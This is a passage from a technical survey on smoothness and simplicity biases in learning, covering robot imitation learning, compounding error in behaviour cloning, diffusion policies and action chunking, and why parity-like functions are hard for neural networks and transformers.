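Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that the original version of L2C2 often smoothed too little, and traced this to its design. The method was supposed to penalise differences in output most strongly between very close states. But to measure distance, it drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each measurement and used the largest. With 17 measurements, the largest number is 0.94 on average, so the method treated nearly every pair of states as far apart and applied a weak penalty. Its measure of the difference between outputs also had an upper limit, so the training signal faded where the outputs differed most. Finally, averaging over the data gave the steepest places too little weight.

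They report that a corrected version made policies smoother on three benchmark tasks with two learning algorithms, while maintaining control performance. They then trained a policy in simulation for a real four-legged robot. The robot walked more smoothly, used energy more efficiently, and coped well with sudden changes in the commanded speed.

Smoothing clearly made control steadier in these experiments, but the evidence that it improves performance under changed conditions is weaker. A new speed command is a much milder change than an unfamiliar surface, and smoothing made Seyde and colleagues' policies only slightly more robust. However, the weakness of the original L2C2 means that when a smoothness penalty fails to help, researchers may learn little about smoothness unless they check that the policy actually became smoother.

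### Responding to the right changes

A robot picking up a cup should ignore a nearby banana but respond when the cup moves. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* that uniform smoothness penalties weaken the robot's response to both objects. They study behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy recorded expert actions.

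Suppose that in one state, the gripper's speed changes by 1 unit for each unit the cup moves and by 0.2 for each unit the banana moves. The usual penalty is the sum of the squares, 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. A small reduction in the response to the cup lowers this penalty five times as much as an equal reduction in the response to the banana. The demonstrations preserve the useful response to the cup only if they show how the expert reacts when the cup is somewhere else.

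Christie and colleagues instead compare responses at neighbouring states. Suppose the responses at a second state are 1 for the cup and −0.2 for the banana. For each state, they build a table from the products of the responses:

first state: (1, 0.2; 0.2, 0.04)

second state: (1, −0.2; −0.2, 0.04)

average: (1, 0; 0, 0.04)

Semicolons separate the rows of each table. The average has an eigenvalue of 1 in the direction of the cup and 0.04 in the direction of the banana. The InneR method penalises only the smallest eigenvalues. Training can reduce this penalty to zero by removing the response to the banana, without weakening the response to the cup. The averaging is essential because each table alone already has an eigenvalue of zero. For any one table, there is always some way to move the cup and the banana together so that their effects cancel.

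In simulated tests with irrelevant measurements or changed conditions, InneR made policies more robust, while the uniform penalties often did worse than plain behaviour cloning. On a real robot arm, InneR raised the average success rate of a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise, from 18% to 57% over three tasks without extra data.

The finding counts against using the Lipschitz constant to measure smoothness in such tasks, since the constant treats every direction of change alike, but it does not count against every form of smoothness. InneR penalises a policy for responding inconsistently at neighbouring states, which is closer to requiring low curvature than low steepness. A linear policy would incur no penalty, however steep, because it responds to a change in state the same way everywhere.

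### Sharper value functions

Experiments on value functions, however, suggest that a bias toward smooth functions can hinder learning. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) found that value networks learned better on continuous control tasks when given Fourier features, which make rapidly varying functions easier to learn.

The way most such algorithms train a value network may explain this. The network's target for one state is the reward received there plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. If the network cannot yet fit a steep part of the value function, the error also enters the targets for earlier states. The targets also change as the policy improves, so a network that is slow to learn rapid variation may never catch up with them.

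This is consistent with Sonigra and Kumar's result because the two experiments changed different functions. For the brick that has to stop in the least time, smoothing a model of its motion should do little harm, but smoothing the value function would blur the steep curve where the brick has just enough room to brake.

### Predicting actions from their effects

Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, credit a bias towards simple functions more directly. They compare behaviour cloning with an inverse dynamics model, which takes two consecutive states and predicts the action that led from one to the other. To act, a robot can first predict the next state an expert would reach, then use the inverse model to find the action that leads there. The state prediction can come from a model trained on videos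 without recorded actions, which are much easier to collect.

In a maze, the inverse model is easy to learn. If the agent moves from position (3, 5) to (4, 5), the action must have been "right". The difference between the two positions determines the action, so a linear classifier can learn the whole rule. The expert's policy is harder to learn because the best direction at each position depends on the layout of the maze, and no linear classifier can represent that policy.

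Morin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on part of each maze and tested them on the rest. Even when both used five-layer networks, the inverse model was more accurate with little data, and the difference was greatest in the more complex mazes. Limited capacity cannot explain this, because the inverse model's network was at least as flexible as the other and had twice as many inputs. Morin and colleagues therefore suggest that training favours simple functions, which helps when the correct function is simple.

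They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment does not distinguish between kinds of simplicity, because subtraction is both a smooth function and a very short program. The maze tests also gave the inverse model the expert's true next state, which removed the hardest part of the problem, deciding where to go.

Morin and colleagues identify another cause, unrelated to smoothness. Suppose an expert crosses an empty grid to the opposite corner by moving right or down at random, since both moves are equally good. A policy given only the current state cannot predict the expert's action better than chance. The inverse model is also given the resulting state, which determines the action. As the expert became more random, behaviour cloning from a small dataset got worse, while a policy based on the inverse model was much less affected.

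Both causes seem to matter outside mazes. Procgen is a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Using the inverse model to label videos with actions far outperformed behaviour cloning in nine of the games but gave little or no gain in the other seven. The average advantage was larger in games where the character moves only when the player acts, without momentum or moving platforms. It also tended to be larger where seeing the next state removed more uncertainty about the action, although the correlation was imperfect.

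The method also did better in most tests with continuous actions. The largest gain came on Push-T, in which a circular tool has to push a T-shaped block into place. Each action is the position the tool should move to, so the inverse model can infer it almost directly from the next state.

### New tasks and new objects

For a robot that has to handle unfamiliar objects, it may matter more which tasks the training data cover. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, prove a bound on how far a cloned policy falls short of the best policy on tasks drawn at random. Apart from the length and reward scale of the task, the quality of the expert and the quality of the fit, the bound depends mainly on two terms, which grow in proportion to

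√(I / m) and 1 / n

Here m is the number of different tasks in the demonstrations, n is the number of demonstrations of each task, and I measures how much information about the particular task the expert uses. More demonstrations of the same tasks shrink only the second term. Halving the first term requires four times as many tasks or an expert who uses a quarter as much information.

Zisselman and colleagues tested the second option by hiding information from the expert. People steered a robot arm by camera to insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes. A mask covered the hole in the image they saw, so they had to search for the right fit, a method that works for many shapes. The policy was trained on the unmasked images, so only the expert's behaviour was different. This policy generalised significantly better to new shapes than one trained on demonstrations by people who could see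 the hole. The same approach improved results on new levels of two maze-like games.

The bound contains no measure of smoothness, yet it correctly predicts which demonstrations will help. It assumes a finite set of possible actions, so it applies to the games but not strictly to a robot arm with continuous movements. Smoothness could still help a network interpolate between the shapes it has seen, but in this experiment the architecture stayed the same and the improvement came from the demonstrations.

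### Changed cameras and pretrained models

Most recent robot policies use camera images and written instructions. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. In *ODE Policy*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve learning on these tasks by building in a different kind of smoothness. Their network outputs the rate at which the action should change, and the robot adds up these changes over time, so its commands cannot jump from one moment to the next. This smoothness in time does not require similar images to produce similar actions.

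After one pass through the training data, the method succeeded in 79.2% of episodes, compared with at most 43.2% for the other methods. Jia and colleagues also report 5.4 times the generalisation of flow matching, a common way to generate actions, at the same stage. Ratios like these partly reflect how little the slower methods have learned by then. Jia and colleagues also shift the starting action of each training segment and teach the network to return to the demonstrated path, so some of the robustness may come from this extra training rather than from smooth commands.

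The results suggest that pretraining has a large effect. The reported ratios imply that flow matching without a large pretrained robot model succeeded in about 13% of episodes after one pass. In π0.5, a large model already trained on robot data, a flow-matching component reached 75.5%, and replacing it with the new method raised success to 96.0%. The two settings also differ in other ways, including network design, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

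LIBERO-plus, a benchmark that Fei and colleagues introduced in 2025, repeats the tasks with different cameras, lighting, backgrounds, object layouts and starting poses. Policies trained from scratch do poorly on it, and they fail almost completely when the camera changes. Large pretrained models do far better overall, but Fei and colleagues found that their success rate could still fall from 95% to below 30% after modest changes. Changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose were among the most damaging.

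The usual smoothness argument does little to explain generalisation to a moved camera, because a small camera movement can change the image a lot. If a white bar four pixels wide moves sideways by four pixels on a black background, exactly as many pixels change as if it had moved by forty. The view from a slightly moved camera can therefore be as far from the training images in pixel distance as a completely different scene, and a policy that changes slowly with the pixels may still choose a very different action.

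Pretraining can help by showing a network many viewpoints, which improves data coverage. It can also teach the network features that barely change when the camera moves, so two views of the same cup have similar features. A policy's actions could then change gradually with those features but sharply with the pixels. Smoothness would partly explain the generalisation, but only because the network had first learned during pretraining which images to treat as similar.

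## Why small errors grow in continuous control

Premise 3 includes the claim that accuracy near the training data is enough for good behaviour. This claim can fail even for a policy that copies an expert almost perfectly at every state the expert visited. The policy's small mistakes take the robot to slightly different states, where the policy has fewer examples to rely on and may make larger mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error.

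### How errors accumulate

Let e(t) be the distance between the robot's state after t steps and the state an expert would have reached. Suppose the robot and its controller together multiply any existing deviation by a at each step, and an imperfect action adds a further ε:

e(t + 1) = a × e(t) + ε

Suppose a robot starts on course, and each step multiplies its existing deviation by a and adds a new error of ε. If a = 0.9, old errors fade and the deviation never exceeds 10ε. If a = 1.1, the deviation reaches about 138,000ε after 100 steps. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre per step then puts the robot about 14 centimetres off course.

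The policy itself affects a. Under premise 3's error bound, 2Kd, where K limits the steepness of both policies, a robot that has drifted a distance e(t) from the expert's path may choose an action that is wrong by 2K × e(t), in addition to the usual ε. Suppose each unit of action moves the state by one unit, and deviations shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step under the expert's control. For the copied policy, we can then guarantee only that

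e(t + 1) ≤ (0.9 + 2K) × e(t) + ε

With K = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, so even a very smooth policy might turn the harmless case into the disastrous one. This is only an upper bound, and it doesn't establish whether errors grow this way when the expert, the policy and the dynamics are all smooth.

### Imitating discrete actions

The calculation is different if the agent chooses among a few discrete actions, such as the buttons of a video game. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability ε at each state the expert visits, and each step earns up to one point. Over H steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Hε. The agent can lose at most the H points available, so the expected loss is at most H²ε, or 10,000ε for 100 steps.

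| Steps | Continuous, a = 0.9 | Continuous, a = 1.1 | Discrete bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5ε | 16ε | 100ε |
| 50 | 9.9ε | 1,160ε | 2,500ε |
| 100 | 10ε | 138,000ε | 10,000ε |
| 200 | 10ε | 1.9 billion ε | 40,000ε |

The columns measure different things, because ε is the size of a mistake in the continuous case and the probability of one in the discrete case. But a quantity that grows exponentially with the horizon eventually exceeds one that grows with its square, whatever the units.

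The discrete bound can also be improved. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study training with the log loss, which is log(1/p) if the policy gave probability p to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss of reward ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

In this bound, n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the largest possible total reward. If each step earns up to one point, R equals the horizon H, so the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H². If the whole task earns at most one point, the bound doesn't depend on H.

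The proof counts a run as wrong if the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in it. Until their first disagreement, both visit the same states. The probability of a disagreement is therefore the same whether we follow the expert or the policy, so the policy is as accurate on its own runs as on the expert's.

The result holds only if the expert is among the N policies and N does not grow with the horizon, which usually means that the policy uses the same weights at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

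Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on an Atari game and on the simulated Walker, adjusting the rewards so that longer runs did not earn more. The loss did not grow with the horizon in either case. The Walker's torques are continuous, so the loss does not always grow exponentially in continuous control.

However, the proof for discrete actions does not cover torques, because it counts any difference from the expert as an error, even applying 2.0001 units of torque where the expert applied 2. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner with n exact examples can estimate a function with a slope of at most 1 to within about 1/n, yet may have zero probability of matching it exactly at a new point. The chance of a "wrong" action is then 100%, so the discrete bound is useless.

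Rounding the torques to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can also grow. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that log-loss training works with rounded actions if the dynamics are stable and the expert's policy is smooth. Smoothness limits the harm from rounding an action, and stability stops that harm from growing.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

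Simchowitz and colleagues then ask whether a learner can avoid compounding error under very favourable conditions, where the dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth and deterministic. The learner is given recordings of the expert but not the dynamics, and it cannot try out actions or get more data from the expert.

They are also exponentially stable, which means that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor per step. More exactly, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two runs of the system,

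distance after t steps ≤ Cρᵗ × (initial distance) + C × Σ ρ^(t−k) × (difference between the actions at step k)

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. If C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and the actions never differ by more than ε, two runs from the same start stay within 10ε of each other. Simchowitz and colleagues require this stability both when the system runs without feedback and when the expert controls it. But the learner's policy may still make the system unstable.

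They show this with two systems that a learner cannot tell apart. The state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the controller adds u to one and v to the other. With one choice of the parameter in their construction, the systems are:

System A: new p = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, new q = −0.6p + 0.2q + v

System B: new p = −0.9p + 0.6q + u, new q = 0.2q + v

Both settle to zero if the controller does nothing. Each also has its own expert:

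Expert A: u = −1.4p − 0.6q, v = 0.6p

Expert B: u = 0.9p − 0.6q, v = 0

With these actions, p becomes zero after one step in both systems, and q shrinks to a fifth of its value. If every demonstration near zero starts with p = 0, both experts choose u = −0.6q and v = 0, and p stays at zero. The recordings from the two systems are then identical, however many the learner collects.

Close to zero, a smooth policy is almost linear. If it copies the demonstrations, it must therefore choose roughly u = kp − 0.6q, where k is a number that the demonstrations do not determine. A small deviation in p then changes as follows:

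System A: new p = (1.4 + k) × p

System B: new p = (k − 0.9) × p

The deviation shrinks in system A only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system B only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of k shrinks it in both. The best compromise is k = −0.25, which makes the deviation grow by 15% per step in either system, or about 1,080-fold in 50 steps.

In system A, copying the expert is worse than doing nothing because the copied term, −0.6q, cancels a natural correction. A positive p pushes q down, and the lower q then pulls p back towards zero. The expert doesn't need this correction because it also corrects p directly, but the demonstrations never show it doing so.

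The first deviation in p comes from an ordinary learning error. In the full construction, some demonstrations start in a separate region, where the right action is a complicated smooth function that the learner can only approximate. From there, the expert reaches exactly p = 0, while the learner ends up slightly to one side of it.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some small εₙ with n demonstrations. But for every method that returns smooth policies of this kind, the family contains a system on which the cost of errors in execution is at least a constant times

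min(1.05^H × εₙ, 1/(ML²))

Here L limits the policy's Lipschitz constant (its steepness) and M limits its curvature. For H = 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,300. The second term caps the guaranteed damage, and the cap falls as L or M rises, so the theorem guarantees the most damage for the smoothest policies. It covers deterministic policies and policies that add the same random noise in every state, regardless of how the method uses the demonstrations.

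Less regular policies can avoid this error growth. In the example, the learner could alternate between the two experts' responses, starting with k = −1.4 and then using k = 0.9. The first response removes the deviation in system A. In system B, it multiplies the deviation by −2.3, and the second response then removes it. Choosing between the responses at random also works most of the time, since the chance that any deviation remains halves at every step. A deterministic policy can do something similar by switching between the responses in ever narrower bands around zero, which makes it extremely rough there.

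### How more varied demonstrations help

The lower bound depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it knew them, it could reject every policy that makes the system unstable. Consulting the expert again would also help. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the standard method for doing this, DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct actions in the states it reaches, and retrains the policy on them. In the example, a single correction at a state where p is not zero would show which expert the learner is copying.

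More varied demonstrations can do the same without further contact. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the states in the demonstrations are "well-spread". Roughly, this means that their probability density at each step after the first changes gradually, with very little probability near the edge of the region it covers. The bound on execution error then grows only in proportion to the horizon. The dynamics need to be stable only under the expert's control.

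This theorem also requires the expert and the learned policy to be smooth. The error then cannot have a tall, narrow spike between the demonstrated states, so when the data are well spread, a low average error implies a low error almost everywhere nearby. Smoothness cannot make up for the missing evidence about p in the example, where all the data near zero lie on a line.

If the system is unstable without control, ordinary demonstrations may not be enough for any method. Simchowitz and colleagues construct such systems in which errors double at every step, up to a limit, even for policies that are rough, random or able to remember the past. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show that collecting the data differently can avoid this. During some demonstrations, they add random noise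 to the expert's actions before the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off its usual path in the directions where errors would grow, so the recordings include the expert's corrections.

On the simulated Cheetah, adding enough noise improved cloned policies about as much as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds. On the Humanoid, adding noise worked more reliably than those methods. This agrees with the earlier finding that walkers trained from varied starting poses coped better with pushes.

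### Diffusion policies and action chunks

Robot engineers already use policies more complicated than a single smooth function of the current state. Diffusion policies turn random noise into an action by repeatedly applying a network trained to recover recorded actions from noisy versions. Many robots also use action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions from one observation and the robot carries them out before the policy runs again.

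Simchowitz and colleagues tested both techniques on a four-dimensional version of their difficult system, with 8,192 training demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. Errors compounded badly under plain cloning with a squared-error loss. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its error in execution rose. A diffusion policy that planned one action at a time did better, and planning in chunks of four or eight actions improved it further.

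Random actions did better than every learned policy by the end of the runs. They caused larger errors at first, but the system's stability kept those errors from accumulating. The researchers built this system to make smooth imitators fail, so the ranking may not hold for a typical robot.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues explain that chunks can help because the policy does not react to deviations while the robot carries out a chunk, which gives a stable system time to reduce them. Suppose deviations shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, but each new plan can double them. After seven steps a deviation has shrunk to 48% of its original size, so doubling it brings it back to only 96%. If a new plan could quadruple deviations, 14 steps would be enough. The necessary chunk length thus grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a new plan can multiply deviations.

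This explanation requires the system to be stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms come close, because the policy sets a desired position and a fast built-in controller moves the arm towards it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues tested the explanation on Tool-Hang, a simulated assembly task that requires a precise insertion. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate drastically, while training the policy to predict further ahead had only a small effect, as we would expect if the benefit comes from not reacting to new observations for a while.

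Newer experiments complicate this explanation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On average over 90 LIBERO tasks, the delayed policies did at least as well as chunking. Part of the reason is that the people giving the demonstrations reacted with a delay, and their recorded actions were easiest to predict from the camera image from ten steps earlier.

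Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but find that acting on older observations often reduces it as much as chunking does. Where delay alone did not match chunking, they attribute the remaining difference to an effect like combining several models. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations, which makes it more robust. When they ran the chunked policy one action at a time with randomly varying delays, it matched ordinary chunking in all their tests, including those on real robots.

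### Which parts of a generative policy matter

Diffusion policies are a type of generative policy, which learns a distribution of actions for each observation. The usual explanation for their success is that people perform the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained with a squared-error loss may average the two and hit the obstacle, while a generative policy can choose one side.

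Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this and other explanations on 28 benchmarks whose inputs included physical measurements, images and written instructions. They compared flow-matching policies with ordinary regression policies that used the same network designs. The two did about equally well on most tasks. The flow-matching policies were clearly better only on a few tasks that require high precision, such as Tool-Hang, and image inputs gave them no particular advantage.

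Differences between demonstrators do not explain the remaining gap well. When Pan and colleagues drew many actions for the same observation, the actions formed a single cluster, even when there were two equally good options. Using the average of 64 draws instead of a single random draw reduced success on Tool-Hang only from 80% to 76%. With human demonstrations, the generative policies had led by 78% to 58%. When a deterministic policy supplied the demonstrations instead, they still led, but by 72% to 64%, so randomness in the human data may account for part of the advantage.

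They also reject the idea that repeated refinement lets a policy change more sharply as the observation changes. To measure steepness, they moved the simulated robot to slightly different states and compared the change in the policy's action with the change in its observation. Averaged over 100 states, the generative policies were less steep than the regression policies:

| Task, from physical measurements | Regression | Flow matching |
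|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Kitchen | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang | 1.71 | 1.41 |

These figures do not support a simple preference for smoother policies either. On Push-T, flow matching halved the steepness but made little difference to success. On Tool-Hang, it reduced steepness by only 18%, yet success rose by 20 percentage points. The figures do not contradict the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, which limits the worst-case guarantees for smooth policies. But they do suggest that something other than greater roughness explains the success of generative policies on these benchmarks.

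Pan and colleagues attribute flow matching's advantage over regression to refinement and training noise. They built a policy that runs the network twice. The first pass predicts an action, and the second receives 0.9 times that prediction and corrects it. During training, both passes learn to output the expert's action, but the second receives a mixture of that action and random noise, so it learns to correct imperfect first guesses. This policy performed about as well as flow matching, which used nine passes. Noise without the second pass was no better than regression, and the second pass without noise was worse.

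All these policies had about the same error on held-out expert data, so that error could not predict which would succeed. But when Pan and colleagues moved the robot slightly off the expert's path, the actions of the generative and two-pass policies stayed closer to combinations of what experts had done in similar states. Pan and colleagues do not know why, and they conjecture that this is linked to the policies' success. They also found that the network design and the chunk length often mattered more than whether the policy was generative.

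### Where smooth control is harder than copying symbols

Imitating an expert over many steps can be harder in continuous control than in tasks with discrete symbols, which is the opposite of what the smoothness explanation suggests. With discrete actions, the expected loss grows at most with the square of the number of steps, although errors can still build up in long chains of reasoning. In continuous control, errors can grow exponentially even when a smooth policy copies a smooth expert on a stable system.

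Simchowitz and colleagues assume smoothness both in the theorem where cloning fails and in the one where it succeeds, so smoothness cannot explain the difference. The second theorem also assumes well-spread demonstrations. They prove that if the learned policy keeps the system exponentially stable, its task loss when run exceeds the expert's by at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total error on the expert's states. With stability constants C = 1 and ρ = 0.9 and a policy with Lipschitz constant L = 1, that factor is 30. Raising L to 10 increases it to 120, but the factor does not grow with the length of the run as long as the system remains stable.

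## Why functions that change with every symbol are hard to learn

According to premise 4, the targets of symbolic tasks are not smooth, so smoothness cannot explain why networks succeed at them. If training also favours smooth functions, as in premise 1, networks should often fail at these tasks. Parity is the natural test case because flipping any single bit changes the answer.

### A gradient that hardly depends on the target

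In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked a secret subset of the input bits at random and trained a network to output the parity of that subset. The network had one hidden layer with ten ReLU units for every input bit, more than enough to represent the function. Training became harder as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits the accuracy never rose above guessing.

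The gradient explains the failure. Let h(x) be the target, with values 1 and −1, and let p(x) be the network's output. For any one weight, let g(x) be the rate at which p(x) changes as that weight moves. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for the weight is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

where the averages run over all strings. Only the average of h(x)g(x) involves the target. It measures the correlation between h and g, and gradient descent has no other source of information about which parity it should learn.

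Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, and no function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. There are 2^d parities on strings of d bits, and the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g(x)². If the target is a randomly chosen parity, its correlation with g is therefore typically smaller than the typical size of g(x) by a factor of √(2^d), which is 32,768 for 30 bits. Training on random examples also adds noise to the gradient, and reducing that noise to the size of the correlation takes about a billion examples, which is roughly the total number of 30-bit strings.

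The examples contain enough information to identify the secret subset, as the earlier case of 11 bits showed. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2 about the subset. With 30 bits, forty random examples are enough to solve the equations more than 99.9% of the time. A deeper or wider network does not help gradient descent, because the argument applies to any network design.

This is strong evidence but not a proof, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent with small batches can learn parities in a reasonable time if the network starts from carefully chosen weights. The construction is very artificial because it makes the network carry out a general-purpose computation, such as solving the equations.

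The same difficulty occurs with real numbers. Suppose the target is cos(v·x), where x is a list of d real numbers, v is an unknown list of d real numbers, and v·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The function oscillates faster as the magnitude of v grows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a theorem that covers such targets when the inputs come from a smooth distribution, such as a bell curve. If both d and the magnitude of v are large, the gradient contains exponentially little information about the target. The target is hard to learn because it varies rapidly in an unknown direction, which can also occur in a physical system. It has derivatives of every order, so the difficulty doesn't depend on discrete symbols.

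### Parities of a few bits and of all bits

The signal depends on how many possible parities the learner has to tell apart. If the secret subset contains three of the 30 bits, there are 4,060 possible parities, and the typical signal can be as large as 1/64 of g. If it contains 15, there are 155 million, and the limit falls to about 1/12,500 of g. Networks can learn parities of a few bits, which also have low sensitivity.

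An argument about telling candidate functions apart does not apply to the parity of all 30 bits, because there is only one such function. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described this case as solvable by a suitable LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory. The LSTM only needs to flip one remembered value whenever it reads a 1. Standard feed-forward networks, however, fail on the full parity too.

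In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved why parity is hard to learn for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random starting weights and a little random noise added at each training step. A ReLU unit is either on or off for a given string, so its gradient depends on how well this on-off pattern correlates with parity. For a unit with random weights and a parity of 101 bits, their bound puts the typical correlation below 0.00001. If all the unit's weights were equal, the correlation would be about 0.04. Useful weights therefore exist, but the gradient is too weak to move the network towards them, so the weights change almost at random.

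The number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity. The theorem assumes a loss that only rewards correlation with the target, and its constants are loose, so with ordinary settings it applies only to parities of at least several hundred bits, although training already fails in experiments at around 30. The theorem still improves on the older explanation because it shows that a single known function is hard to learn, not just that some function among many is.

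### Sensitive functions in transformers

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer updates the numbers it holds for each position in a sequence by taking weighted averages across positions, a mechanism called attention. If all n positions are weighted equally, each symbol has a weight of 1/n. When the bits are 1 and −1, flipping one of 100 bits changes the average by only 0.02, but it changes the parity from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1.

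A transformer can magnify such small differences with layer normalisation, which rescales its internal values. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that, as strings get longer, a transformer that computes parity needs larger weights or stronger magnification, and that either way its output becomes very sensitive to small errors in the weights.

Suppose a network estimates the number of ones in a string and then checks whether the estimate is closer to an even or an odd number. If one weight makes the estimate 1% too high, a count of 10 becomes 10.1 and the answer is still right, but a count of 100 becomes 101, which is odd, so the answer is wrong. The same error would matter little for majority, which only checks whether more than half the symbols are ones, because 120 ones out of 200 would become 121.2, still well above half.

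Hahn and Rofin move all the weights a tiny distance in a random direction and measure the average squared change in the output. For a transformer with outputs of 1 and −1, they prove that in the limit of long strings this change is at least

(average sensitivity) / (number of bits)

apart from a correction that is small when the network is much wider than it is deep. For parity the ratio is 1, as large a change as if the disturbed network always gave the output 0. For majority, whose average sensitivity grows with the square root of the length, the ratio shrinks towards zero. Transformers that compute parity on long strings therefore sit at sharp, isolated points among the possible weight settings, and their close neighbours compute much less sensitive functions.

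The earlier example with two weights showed that the sharpness of a loss generally depends on how the weights represent a function. Hahn and Rofin's theorem is consistent with this because it sets only a minimum sharpness, which applies to every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function, whatever its weights.

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. With parity as the target, sharpness rose steadily with length. With majority, the first bit or the average of the bits as the target, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. When transformers learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Small transformers can therefore learn parity at this length, although Hahn and Rofin left out the runs that failed to converge. Their theorem describes the set of good solutions, not how training reaches them, and it covers only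 networks that produce one output for the whole string. It also doesn't apply when a network writes out intermediate results, since each step can then have low sensitivity.

### Evidence of a bias towards low sensitivity

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared the functions that transformers and LSTMs tend to compute. With random weights, transformers computed less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. During training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, but transformers ended with less sensitive functions than LSTMs. When the target depended on only a few bits and some training labels were wrong, transformers generalised almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings.

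Hahn and Rofin repeated part of this comparison with random functions of ten bits. They trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings and used it to label the rest. The completed function was less sensitive than the original, especially with little training data. A bias towards low sensitivity does not help here, because nobody can predict the missing values of a random function.

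Vasudeva and colleagues extended such measurements beyond strings of bits. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), they found that lower sensitivity correlated with greater robustness and flatter solutions. As in the earlier studies of image networks, this correlation does not show which of these properties causes the others.

Random transformers tend to compute functions with low average sensitivity, even though these are no more common than functions with high average sensitivity. Multiplying any function of n bits with outputs 1 and −1 by parity changes its average sensitivity from s to n − s, because flipping a bit changes the product exactly when it leaves the original unchanged. This pairs every function above n/2 with one below it, so a network equally likely to compute any function would have an expected average sensitivity of n/2.

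These experiments date from before 2025 and used small models, and newer work both strengthens and complicates their findings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on sufficiently long inputs, a transformer with random weights is certain to have some strings where flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. The function that returns the first bit has no such strings, because flipping the first bit always changes the output. The theory therefore predicts that transformers cannot effectively learn this function, but in the paper's experiments they learn it well at practical lengths. So results about the limit of long strings can overstate how hard a function is to learn at the lengths people use.

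The bias toward low sensitivity can also do harm when the labels are correct but some of the input bits are wrong. The earlier noise sensitivity figures showed that random flips change the output of parity far more often than that of a function that copies one bit, so noise hides the sensitive parts of a target most. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such inputs can learn a simpler function than the true one, depending on the target. LSTMs have a weaker bias but generally failed as well, so a weaker bias was not enough by itself.

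### Activation functions learned for each dataset

If a bias towards simple functions hinders learning on some tasks, changing that bias should improve the results. Teney and colleagues tested this in 2025 by using an algorithm to design the activation function. They described its graph by about 50 points joined with straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or wavy. An inner loop repeatedly trained a new network with the current shape, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. They then kept the finished activation function fixed and trained further networks in the usual way.

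For classifying small images, the activation functions found by the search were only slightly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it produced a slightly rounded version that closely resembles GeLU, which is already common in transformers. Engineers seem to have found a good activation function for images by trial and error.

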